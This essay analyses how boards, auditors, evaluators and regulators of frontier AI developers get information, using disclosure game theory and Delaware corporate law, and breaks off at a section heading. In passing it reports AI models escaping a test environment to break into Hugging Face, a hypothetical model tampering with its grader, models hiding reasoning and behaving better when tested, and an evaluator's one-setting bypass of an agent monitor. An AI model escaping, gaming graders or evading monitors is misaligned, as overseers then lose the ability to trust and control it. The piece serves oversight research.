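# Information rights for the overseers of frontier AI developers

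## Who oversees an AI developer, and what an information right is

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Like any large company, it has managers who run it and overseers whose job is to check the managers. The overseers are its board of directors, auditors, outside evaluators and government regulators. Nearly everything an overseer wants to know is in the developer's computers and files or known by its staff, and managers usually select, shorten and explain it before the overseer sees it. Managers therefore know things that matter to the overseer's judgment but that the overseer does not know, which economists call information asymmetry.

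One remedy is an information right, which is an overseer's enforceable claim to see records, systems, places or people without depending on management's goodwill. An overseer can have wide access without such a right, but then it cannot insist on keeping that access if the company objects. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive access much like an Anthropic employee's. That announcement is compatible with the objection Gyges had made a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke.

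### The overseers and their powers

A board of directors appoints the chief executive and approves the company's largest commitments. At an AI developer, it may also have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or to keep training. If it learns of a problem, it can delay the release, order an investigation or dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. It can do so within days and in private. Its oversight is limited because directors mostly work part time and rely on papers that managers prepare. Some boards delegate closer oversight to a committee or to internal auditors, employees who check the company's procedures on the board's behalf. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to data, systems, property and personnel. But the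 paper also warns that giving more people access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) creates its own dangers.

An auditor decides whether the evidence supports a company's claim, or whether the company has kept to a standard. An outside evaluator has the looser job of measuring what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, and reporting the results. People confuse the two often enough that METR once published a statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, to explain that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Neither an auditor nor an evaluator can stop a training run. They can refuse to sign, resign, or publish as much as their contract allows. Their bad news therefore has to reach somebody with more power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the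 full report, while the public gets a shortened or redacted one.

A regulator decides whether the developer has broken the law and what to do about it. It can fine or sue the company, and under some statutes it can order a product off the market. No evaluator has comparable powers. But a regulator can act only on what its statute covers, and the statute can have surprising gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, did not oblige OpenAI to report this. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

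### What there is to see

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that a developer could let an auditor see. The table groups the ones that matter most here.

| What there is to see | What an overseer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Released models | How the product behaves, with its safeguards on or off |
| Unreleased models | What the company's own staff and AI agents already use |
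| Checkpoints (saved copies of a model at stages of its training) | When a behaviour appeared, and whether it went away or only out of sight |
| Raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers) | Whether the model notices tests, or plans something its answer leaves out |
| Training data and records | Which behaviour the training rewarded |
| Logs of internal use | What AI agents did inside the company, and who reviewed the alarms |
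| Incident records | What went wrong, when staff noticed, and whom they told |
| Compute records | Whether the computing power used matches the training runs declared |
| Minutes and decision records | Who approved a release, and on what evidence |
| Staff | How a written procedure works on an ordinary day |

Their list also includes the management representation, a signed statement by managers that an auditor records but has not checked. It is the easiest evidence to collect, and auditors rely on it heavily at the lowest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe.

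Anyone with an account can query a released model, which is called black-box access. White-box access also lets the overseer inspect the model's weights and internal workings. Querying a released model is useful, but it may not reveal how the model developed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's tendency to pursue a hidden aim while seeming to follow instructions can grow during training, then no longer be visible because the model has learned to make its reasoning look innocent. The paper also cites measurements from one phase of training OpenAI's o3, when the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An overseer with access only to the final model could not have observed this increase. Tests of the final model are also less reliable if it can tell them from real use, because it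 may behave better when tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deception, gives this as a reason for white-box access.

Much of the danger lies outside the public product. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal models undergoing internal testing. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made the system much less likely to monitor it. METR judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and it could not have been found by talking to Claude, Anthropic's public model.

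Developers can choose to give outsiders access to some of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Six questions about any right to see

In a hypothetical case, a model learns during a training run to tamper with the program that grades its work. Engineers notice, repair the program, restart the run from an earlier checkpoint and record all this in the run's incident log. Two months later, an overseer who has heard only that the run had "some grading issues" asks for the log. What the overseer gets depends on the answers to six questions.

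1. What may the overseer see?
2. Does it come from the source or from management's summary?
3. Who selects it?
4. When may the overseer see it, and with how much notice?
5. What follows a refusal or a false answer?
6. To whom may the overseer pass it on?

If the right covers only safety tests of released models, the log falls outside it, and the company can decline to share it without breaching its duty to disclose. The one outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident had a narrow scope. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions settled in advance and, as Goyal and colleagues note, could not query the main model involved. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see.

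Even if the log is in scope, the company may send only a two-page memo about it. Every sentence in the memo may be accurate, while the memo leaves out the entry in which an engineer admitted to not knowing how long the tampering had gone on. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, a developer's own written assessment of the dangers of its models, shows how much wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private one, which METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". I would hesitate to call the public sentence false, but someone who read only the public version would have come away with a different idea of how close the company was to a factor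 of 2.

Management could hand over raw log entries word for word and still choose which ones the overseer sees. An overseer who gets twelve genuine entries out of ninety learns little about the other seventy-eight unless they picked the twelve themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that at OpenAI, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found the first set of transcripts limited and asked for a fuller one. The investigators had to know enough about the material to see that something was missing.

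In two months, the company may also have released the model or deleted the checkpoint needed to reproduce the tampering. A week's notice gives staff time to find the file, but also time to edit it if they are dishonest. Charnock and colleagues describe options ranging from visits at the developer's discretion to unannounced visits at the evaluator's, and recommend continuous assessment because the systems change so fast.

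A developer may refuse an evaluator's request for information or send a doctored log. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give evaluators their reasons for any denial, which is better than silence but does not penalize the developer. An evaluator who works by invitation can record the refusal or leave. Gyges contrasts this with the position of bank supervisors, who work for the government and are backed by criminal law.

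Finally, an overseer that has read the log may want to tell others what it learned. Limits on disclosure hurt a board less than an evaluator, because a board can act on what it knows without telling anybody, while disclosure is almost the only power an evaluator has. Developers therefore bargain for a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report before publication. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

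### When information is not what the overseer lacked

Suppose the invented model goes on to do serious harm. Outsiders would see only that the overseer failed to prevent it, which could have happened for several reasons. The overseer may never have received the log. It may have received the log but not understood that tampering with a grader can be a sign of worse behavior to come. It may have understood this but softened its report because the company funds it. It may have protested to people who had no duty to listen. Or it may have had the power to stop the release but chosen not to use it because a competitor's launch was a week away. A stronger information right directly fixes only the first of these problems, since the others are failures of expertise, independence, power and will.

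None of these is hypothetical in AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. If Cotra is right, an overseer could hold every record in the table above and still not know what to conclude. Overseers also need the capacity to analyze what they receive. The Hugging Face investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and Charnock and colleagues put the cost of their AI-assisted analysis at about $400,000.

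The most contentious issue is whether evaluators are independent. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges makes a stronger criticism of METR, citing its staff's social ties to AI companies, which METR has disclosed, and its acceptance of free model use from developers in place of cash. These are real conflicts of interest, but they have not kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is only one case, but it suggests that an evaluator can depend on a company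 and still publish findings the company dislikes.

*Evaluating AI capabilities*, by the advocacy group Torchbearer Community, relays the argument that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. That is too strong, since a published warning can prompt customers, courts or legislators to act even when they have no duty to. But an evaluator with excellent access may still lack the power to make anyone act on its warnings.

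The causes also affect one another. An overseer without expertise does not know which log to request, and one that depends on the company may know but not ask. An overseer with the power to punish may get the log without invoking any right, because managers would rather not provoke it. So when an inquiry finds that a board or a regulator "did not have the information", that lack may be a symptom of another weakness. It helps to look at what the overseer did with the information it had. If it had the full log for a month before the release and did not act, a stronger right would probably have changed nothing. If it asked for the log, got the memo, and acted within days of finally seeing the original, the problem was a lack of information. An overseer that never asked is harder to judge, because it may have been indifferent, or nobody may have told it that the log existed.

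## Theory: when an overseer can believe a report from management

An overseer who never sees the original records still has management's report, and even a report from an interested party can be useful. Economists have long studied how useful such reports are, usually in the case of a seller who knows the quality of a product and a buyer who does not. A developer and its overseer are in much the same position. The economists' answers come from small mathematical games in which each side knows what the other wants and acts accordingly. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing only its own.

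### Reports that nobody can check

Suppose the safety of an AI model is a number between 0 and 1. Management knows the number, while the overseer knows only that every value is equally likely. Management sends the overseer a report, in which it can write anything because nobody will check it. The overseer then gives the model a safety rating. The overseer wants the rating to equal the true number, but management wants it to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because the company would bear the whole cost of a delay but only part of the harm from an accident. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rating and the one it wants.

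*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses games of this kind. Honest reporting of exact figures cannot last in them. If the overseer believed every figure, management would add 0.1. If the overseer learned to subtract 0.1, management would add 0.2, and so on until the figures conveyed nothing. Less precise reports can still be informative. In equilibrium, management in effect reports only which interval the true figure lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof of the same theorem.

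To find the intervals, suppose management has two messages, "below x" and "above x". An overseer who hears "below x" does best to choose the middle of that interval, x/2. An overseer who hears "above x" chooses (1 + x)/2. If the AI model's safety is exactly x, management must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise managers just to one side of x would switch. Management at x wants a rating of x + 0.1, so that number has to lie halfway between the two ratings:

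x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + 1/4

This gives x = 0.3, with ratings of 0.15 and 0.65. If the true value is 0.25, management would like a rating of 0.35. It truthfully reports "below 0.3" only because its one available lie, "above 0.3", would produce a rating 0.30 too high, while the truth produces one only 0.20 too low.

There is no room for a third message. The same condition applies at every boundary, so each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but only 1 is available.

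For a general bias b, the boundary between two messages falls at 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that point, even a report of just "low" or "high" is no longer credible. The management of the worst possible AI model, with safety 0, wants a rating of 0.25. Admitting that the model is the worst would bring a rating of 0, while sending the same message as everyone else would bring the average, 0.5. Both are equally far from 0.25, and the managers of every better AI model strictly prefer the average. All managers therefore send the same message, and the overseer learns nothing from it.

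At a bias of 0.1, two crude messages still cut the overseer's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. Management also suffers from not being believed. Its average loss is the overseer's average squared error plus the square of its own bias, which comes to 0.041 with two messages. If it could commit to telling the truth, its loss would be only 0.01. So before management knows how its AI model will turn out, it should welcome an inspection right that makes its reports credible. Once it has a bad result, it would prefer that the right did not exist, which is a good reason to settle such rights in advance.

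All of this assumes that management wants a rating only a little above the truth. If it wants the highest possible rating whatever the truth is, it will always send whichever message brings the higher rating, and the overseer can learn nothing from it. A developer in a close race to release may be nearer to that case than to a bias of 0.1.

### Reports that the overseer can check

The conclusion is very different if management can be vague but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples for free after the sale, so the seller can't get away with a false label. The seller may still write "at least six", or write nothing. A sensible buyer reads "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have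 earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes that an unlabelled box is empty.

Applied to safety ratings, the argument runs in steps. If the overseer gave every silent developer the average rating of 0.5, developers with better results than that would publish them. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 would publish, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that in his version of the game the seller discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium in which the buyer acts on what the report implies. (Without that condition there is also an odd equilibrium in which the buyer has resolved to ignore all reports and the seller therefore sends useless ones.)

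Grossman's model is the best theoretical case against information rights. Grossman asked whether the law must force sellers to disclose information or only forbid them to lie, and in his model forbidding lies is enough. If AI developers were like his apple seller, a ban on false statements and a suspicious overseer would lead them to disclose everything.

The argument holds only if checking is free and the overseer is as suspicious as Grossman's buyer. As Milgrom points out, the buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few overseers of AI developers can do. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify how many pieces of evidence the seller has, but did not pursue the idea.

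Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without harming future earnings. Dye's explanation is that managers sometimes have nothing to disclose, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is concealing something.

Suppose 75 of 100 developers have run a certain safety test, and an overseer cannot tell which ones. Results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, the 25 developers with results below 1/3 stay silent, as do the 25 that have not run the test. The untested developers would be expected to score 1/2 on average, while the results being hidden average 1/6. The overseer therefore rates all 50 silent developers at 1/3, so a developer with a result below 1/3 has no reason to disclose it.

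Making untested developers rare helps less than one might hope. If 99 of the 100 have run the test, the nine with results below 1/11 still keep quiet, because the overseer cannot tell them apart from the one developer that has no result.

Knowing which tests exist would help an overseer. In a later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that the threshold below which a firm withholds its information falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has any. For AI developers, this suggests that a right to a complete list of the tests they have run could provide much of the benefit of a right to the results. An overseer with the list can assume the worst about a missing result, as Grossman's buyer does about an unlabelled box.

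### Evidence that management picks

Overseers also have limited time to review evidence. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N items of evidence. In equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable items. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown.

Suppose a developer has done 100 training runs, and three of them show a fault such as tampering with the grader. If an overseer picks 30 runs at random, the chance of missing all three faulty runs is 70/100 × 69/99 × 68/98, or about 34%. To bring that chance below 5%, the overseer would have to pick 63 runs.

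If management chooses the runs instead, it can hand over the 97 clean ones. The overseer will then miss the fault every time, despite reading more than three times as many runs as the overseer who drew 30 at random. So the share of the records that an overseer has read is a poor measure of how well it has checked the company.

If a company did 100 runs but lists only 97, an overseer who doesn't know about the other three can't demand them or assume the worst about them, as Milgrom's buyer would. Random sampling has the same weakness, because the overseer can draw only from the runs on the list. One remedy is to check the list against the company's computing records, from which runs are harder to omit.

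### When checking is expensive and lying has a price

In the cases so far, a sender could either lie without consequence or not lie at all. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with the case in between, in which a sender can lie but faces some bad consequence for it. Most law fits this case, because an overseer checks some reports and punishes the false ones it finds.

Checking costs money too. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts between people whose income is known only to themselves unless somebody pays to verify it. His theory offers one explanation of why ordinary debt is simple. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender needs to pay to inspect the books only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay it.

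An overseer of AI developers who followed the lender's rule would have to verify nearly every report. Borrowers rarely claim that they can't repay, but developers claim with every release that their model is safe enough, and that claim is just as self-serving. It would take less work to check some reports at random and rely on punishment to deter false ones.

Whether that works depends on a simple condition. Let p be the chance that the overseer detects a false report, F the penalty, and G what management gains from the falsehood. If management weighs only gains and losses, and keeps the gain even when caught, it will tell the truth only if

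p × F > G

Inspection cannot deter a false report if the penalty is smaller than the gain from lying, even if detection is certain. Suppose that admitting to a fault would delay a launch and cost the developer $50 million, while the largest fine for a false report is $10 million. Inspectors read every log, so they are certain to detect a lie. Management still lies, because paying the fine leaves the developer $40 million better off than delaying the launch. To deter the lie, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, or $250 million if inspectors caught only one false report in five.

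In this case the inspectors acted only after the launch. If they instead read the log beforehand and can block the launch, management gains its $50 million only if the lie escapes detection, and the condition becomes p × F > (1 − p) × G. The same $10 million fine is then enough as long as the chance of detection is above about 83%.

Management will also weigh the penalty for refusing access against the cost of disclosure. If withholding the log costs $1 million and disclosing it would cost $10 million, management will withhold it. The overseer can counter this by treating a refusal as proof that the log contains the worst, but a regulator that has to justify its decisions in court may not be free to do so.

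Penalties also cannot grow without limit. Grossman points out that a seller who cannot prove a product's quality can offer a full warranty instead, so that the buyer no longer needs to know the quality. Similarly, a developer could accept liability for all the harm its AI models cause. But no company can pay out more than it is worth, so the developer could not keep this promise after the catastrophes that worry overseers most.

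### Stricter boards that hear less

Unlike a buyer or an inspector, a board also gives advice that management wants. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models this situation. A chief executive has to choose a project and knows which group of projects is worth studying. The directors have expertise that the chief executive lacks, but they have time to study only one group, so their advice is useless unless they know which group is relevant. They sometimes find this out for themselves, and otherwise they depend on the chief executive to tell them.

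Sharing information with the board is risky for the chief executive, who prefers a somewhat different project from the shareholders and enjoys being in charge. Let I be the board's independence, from 0 to 1, g the gap between the two preferred projects, and v the error that remains after the board gives informed advice. In the model, an uninformed board takes over the decision with probability I × g², and an informed board with probability I × (g² + v). Informing the board therefore raises the chief executive's chance of losing control by I × v. This added risk grows with the board's independence, but the value of good advice does not.

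The chief executive tells the board everything if the board's strictness is below a certain threshold, and nothing if it is above. Suppose good advice is worth roughly $5 million to the chief executive and staying in control is worth $100 million. With a friendly board, candour might raise the chance of being overruled by three percentage points, an expected cost of $3 million. That is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive shares the information. With a strict board, candour might raise the chance by eight points, an expected cost of $8 million, so the chief executive withholds it.

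Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders sometimes do better with a less independent board. They also show that if the chief executive is likely enough to be the only one with the relevant information, shareholders always choose a board that the chief executive will share it with. AI developers closely resemble that case. I still would not take this result as advice to give them less independent boards, because the model counts only returns to shareholders. Leniency toward management does more harm when the board is also supposed to protect the public.

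A legal right to information would remove the effect only in part, and Adams and Ferreira's reasoning suggests why. They acknowledge that their board could threaten to punish a chief executive who stays silent, since the chief executive in the model always knows something. They rule this out because part-time directors may not know what to ask for. To formalize this, they suggest supposing that the chief executive sometimes has no information, so that punishing silence would often mean punishing a chief executive who had nothing to disclose. Dye found the same obstacle.

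A right to information therefore works for anything the board can name, such as an incident log, a list of training runs or the raw results of a test. The board can get these even if the chief executive does not want to share them. The right does not cover an engineer's unwritten worry or the chief executive's private opinion of it. Managers who expect a strict board to read everything may also write less down, which the model does not take into account.

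Another solution is to have different people advise and monitor management. Several European countries have a separate supervisory board, and Adams and Ferreira find that this split removes the chief executive's reason to hide things from the advisers. Outside evaluators of AI developers often do both jobs. For example, the METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system found a flaw that the company could then fix, which gives developers a good reason to let evaluators in. If evaluators could also block releases, developers might invite them less often. Anyone who gives evaluators that power should therefore give them a right of access at the same time.

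### What the models predict and what they leave out

These results lead to several predictions that could turn out to be wrong in practice. Unchecked reports will become vaguer as management's interests move away from the overseer's, for instance as a launch date approaches. Developers will publish more of their bad results once overseers have a list of the tests, even if nobody can demand the results. Extra inspections after the fact will achieve little while the penalty is smaller than the gain. A board that becomes stricter will learn less from conversation but no less from records it can insist on seeing. Experiments and studies of what directors know could test how far people behave this way.

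The models also make important simplifications. They treat management as a single person, but a chief executive depends on reports from engineers and team leaders, who may already have slanted them. Grossman assumes that the seller and buyer will never deal with each other again, because that gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead. A developer that meets the same evaluator every few months has a reputation to protect, which should make it more honest than Grossman's seller. Finally, the models assume that overseers always understand the evidence and act on it, which may not be true of real overseers.

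The most serious omission is the possibility that managers do not know the truth themselves. Dye allows for this, but in his model chance determines whether a manager is informed. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015), the sender must spend resources to learn anything. She then passes on everything she knows, because she would not have spent resources on information she meant to hide. An overseer may still learn very little from a manager like this, even though she hides nothing.

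An AI developer can decide not to test whether a model tampers with its grader, and then truthfully report that it has no evidence of tampering. Heavier penalties for concealing results make this more tempting, because a developer that never runs the test has no result to conceal. A right to see records doesn't help if the test was never run, so the overseer needs the power to run it or to make management run it.

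## Company law: what directors, shareholders and auditors may see

A majority of a company's directors can tell management to run a test it has not run and report the result, because section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts the company's business under the board's direction. A single director cannot do this but has a personal right to read the company's records.

Delaware law matters most here because US courts settle disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. Meta also incorporated there in 2004, but the press reported in 2025 that it was considering a move to Texas. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Of the other large companies that build or finance frontier models,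 Amazon is incorporated in Delaware and Microsoft in Washington State, according to H2O's *Corporations*, an online legal casebook. British law also matters because Google DeepMind's main company is English.

### A director's right to inspect

Under section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law, any director may examine the company's "books and records, and other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, for an order. The company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, which helps directors because they seldom have evidence for a suspicion before they see the records.

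A director can lose this advantage. One director sought records from a company under investigation for Medicaid fraud, but during the case withheld documents and refused to answer questions about the investigation. In a report published by the Delaware Courts, the official hearing the dispute recommended that the director should have to prove a proper purpose. The director did so, and the official recommended ordering the company to produce certain materials that the other directors had received.

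A 2013 dispute at Morgans Hotel Group shows how a board majority can withhold information from one of its own members. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans and a founder of its largest shareholder, which had announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. Without telling Kalisman, the other directors prepared to transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to investors controlled by one of them. The company's lawyer told him that no transaction was under consideration. On March 29 he received eleven documents totaling 385 pages, and another 77 pages later that day, for meetings the next afternoon. The board approved the deal over his objection.

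When Kalisman sued, the company tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from him as privileged, meaning confidential between lawyer and client. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, the judge, Laster (2013), held that Kalisman could see the advice from before the day of the vote. All directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers, so the company "cannot pick and choose" which of them to inform. It also could not refuse for fear of a leak, because it could sue him if he misused the information. Concrete evidence that he planned to misuse it might have changed the result.

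Laster recognised three situations in which a company can withhold privileged material from a director. The first is when the director agreed to the limit in advance. The second is when the board openly appointed a committee without the director and that committee hired its own lawyers. The third is when the director and the company are so plainly in conflict that the director can no longer expect to be the lawyers' client. These exceptions do not cover an ordinary incident log, but they could matter after a safety incident, because companies often ask lawyers to run the investigation, which can make its findings privileged.

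Laster ruled two days after Kalisman filed his motion, which is fast for a court, but the board had voted on the deal more than two weeks earlier. An AI company can release a model in less time than that, so a director who expects trouble has to ask for records well before the company's decision. Section 220(d) also covers only records, so it gives a lone director no express right to question an engineer or run tests on a model. It is unclear whether a checkpoint counts as a corporate record.

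A majority of directors has the simpler remedy of replacing the chief executive. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026) describes how this happened at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. Its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, gave the board an annual budget in 2019, 2020 and 2021 because the company's loan documents required one. He stopped once the company had repaid the loan. Directors found out about new property purchases when the public did. His personal lawyer, who was also the corporate secretary, drafted board minutes in a way that protected management, and two directors who objected to the wording eventually gave up.

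Three directors suspended Demoulas and later dismissed him, partly because he resisted oversight and partly because they feared he was preparing a staff walkout. After a trial, Laster upheld their decision. The three had also formed a committee that kept another director out of their discussions for five months, because they thought he would pass information to Demoulas. Laster held that this belief had to be sincere and rational, but did not have to be correct. A board majority at an AI developer could exclude a safety-minded colleague on similar grounds.

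### The protection for directors who do not look

Section 141(e) makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on advice from outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. According to Uebler (2010), Delaware law had by then protected directors' reliance on experts for more than six decades. The usual justification, which H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* repeats, is that directors cannot be expected to verify every detail. This is sensible, since part-time directors don't have time to check every figure.

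But the protection gives directors a reason not to use their right to inspect. In the hypothetical case of the model that tampered with its grader, suppose a director reads only management's memo, believes it and votes for release. Section 141(e) will probably protect her if shareholders sue, even if the memo left out the worst entry in the log.

If she demands the log instead, she takes on more legal risk. Once she finds that entry, she can no longer claim to have relied on the memo in good faith. She has to raise the problem with the board, and if she stays silent, a court might later find that she consciously disregarded her duty. She also has to spend a weekend reading the log, and she may annoy a chief executive whose cooperation she needs.

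This protection requires good faith, so it does not cover a director who has good reason to doubt a report or who deliberately avoids the facts. But outsiders will find it hard to prove what a director suspected. Delaware also lets companies use their charters to exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies have done so. A director who never thinks to ask for the log therefore faces little risk in court.

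### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware's judges have partly made up for this by requiring directors to try in good faith to make sure that a reasonable information and reporting system exists, so that bad news reaches the board. The rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company's payments to doctors. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no such effort, or if they set up a system and then consciously ignore it. A company's charter can excuse directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

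For years shareholders almost always lost these cases. An exception came after Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, compared what managers had known with what the board minutes recorded. Managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The 2014 minutes mentioned none of them but recorded that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The board met on February 19, 2015, six days after the company learned of positive tests by Texas officials, and again did not discuss listeria. It first discussed listeria two days after a recall began.

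Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular time in its meetings to discuss the subject. No rule required managers to send the board safety reports, and they passed on favourable news but withheld bad news. The directors argued that government inspectors visited the plants regularly and that management received the results. Strine replied that this showed only what management knew. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's board could not defend itself by saying that an outside evaluator had sent its findings to management.

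The Court of Chancery found similar gaps in its 2021 decision on Boeing, which followed two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. According to the shareholders' complaint, no committee of Boeing's board was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee focused on financial risk. The board did not discuss safety regularly or require management to report on it, so it heard about safety only when managers chose to raise it, and what they said was mostly favourable. The directors settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. Their insurers paid, so the settlement was a weaker warning to other directors than its size would imply.

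Both courts were deciding whether the cases could proceed, so they assumed that the shareholders' factual claims were true. Neither case established at trial what the directors knew.

The duty is also easy to satisfy with formal procedures. In the cases that Strine distinguished from Blue Bell's, shareholders usually lost because the board had a committee or received regular reports. General Motors' directors won even though a defect had killed customers, because the company had a system for reporting risks and the shareholders argued only that the system should have been better. In another case, the directors won even though managers had deliberately hidden information from the audit committee. So *Caremark* requires a board to set up a reporting system, but it does not ensure that the reports are complete. An AI developer's board that receives a quarterly safety summary from management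 would probably meet the standard, even if every summary omitted the incident logs.

Whether the duty covers AI safety is also unsettled. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream. The same argument seems strong for a company that sells mainly AI models, and weaker for Alphabet. The duty is easiest to enforce when the company has broken a law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. It did so partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company itself had broken the law. Statutes such as California's SB 53 make some safety failures illegal, so they may strengthen a board's duty to stay informed.

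### What shareholders can see since 2025

The Blue Bell shareholder could make his case because he had first used section 220 to obtain company records. Shareholders' right to inspect records has always been narrower than directors'. They once needed only a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing, not proof of it, under a Delaware Supreme Court decision (reproduced by FindLaw) that also warned against fishing expeditions. Reed Smith's *Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2021) quotes a court's description of the "credible basis" standard as "the lowest possible burden of proof".

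Shareholders could sometimes find out which records existed. A lower court let shareholders of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, question a company representative about what records there were "and who has them". The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in an opinion by Traynor (2020). Dye's model of disclosure shows why knowing which records exist is valuable even without seeing them.

In March 2025 Delaware amended section 220 through SB 21. The bill's supporters wanted to spare companies expensive searches through emails and to discourage them from leaving the state. Shareholders can now ordinarily inspect only the records on a closed list, which includes the charter and bylaws, board minutes, three years of annual financial statements, and materials the board received in connection with its actions. To get any other specific record, a shareholder must show a "compelling need"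 and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is "necessary and essential" to a proper purpose. Companies may redact anything not specifically related to that purpose.

The list consists mostly of records of what the board was told and did. A shareholder can use them to show that directors never heard about a problem, but will find it hard to show that managers knew. In the Blue Bell case, government inspection reports supplied some of the evidence of what managers knew. A shareholder in an AI developer that no government inspector has visited may have nothing comparable. If directors heard a briefing and took no action, the shareholder may be unable to get even the briefing materials, because the list covers only materials connected with "actions taken by the board".

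The amendments give managers another reason to keep a damaging document away from the board. A shareholder may later be able to read an incident log that managers attach to the papers for a release decision, but if they only describe the log in a sentence, the shareholder may get only that sentence. Not keeping minutes helps managers less, because the court can then order the company to produce an equivalent record.

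Directors keep their wider access. The closed list now defines "books and records" throughout section 220, but the paragraph on directors also covers "other corporate records", and the company still has to prove that a director's purpose is improper.

### Auditors in Britain and the United States

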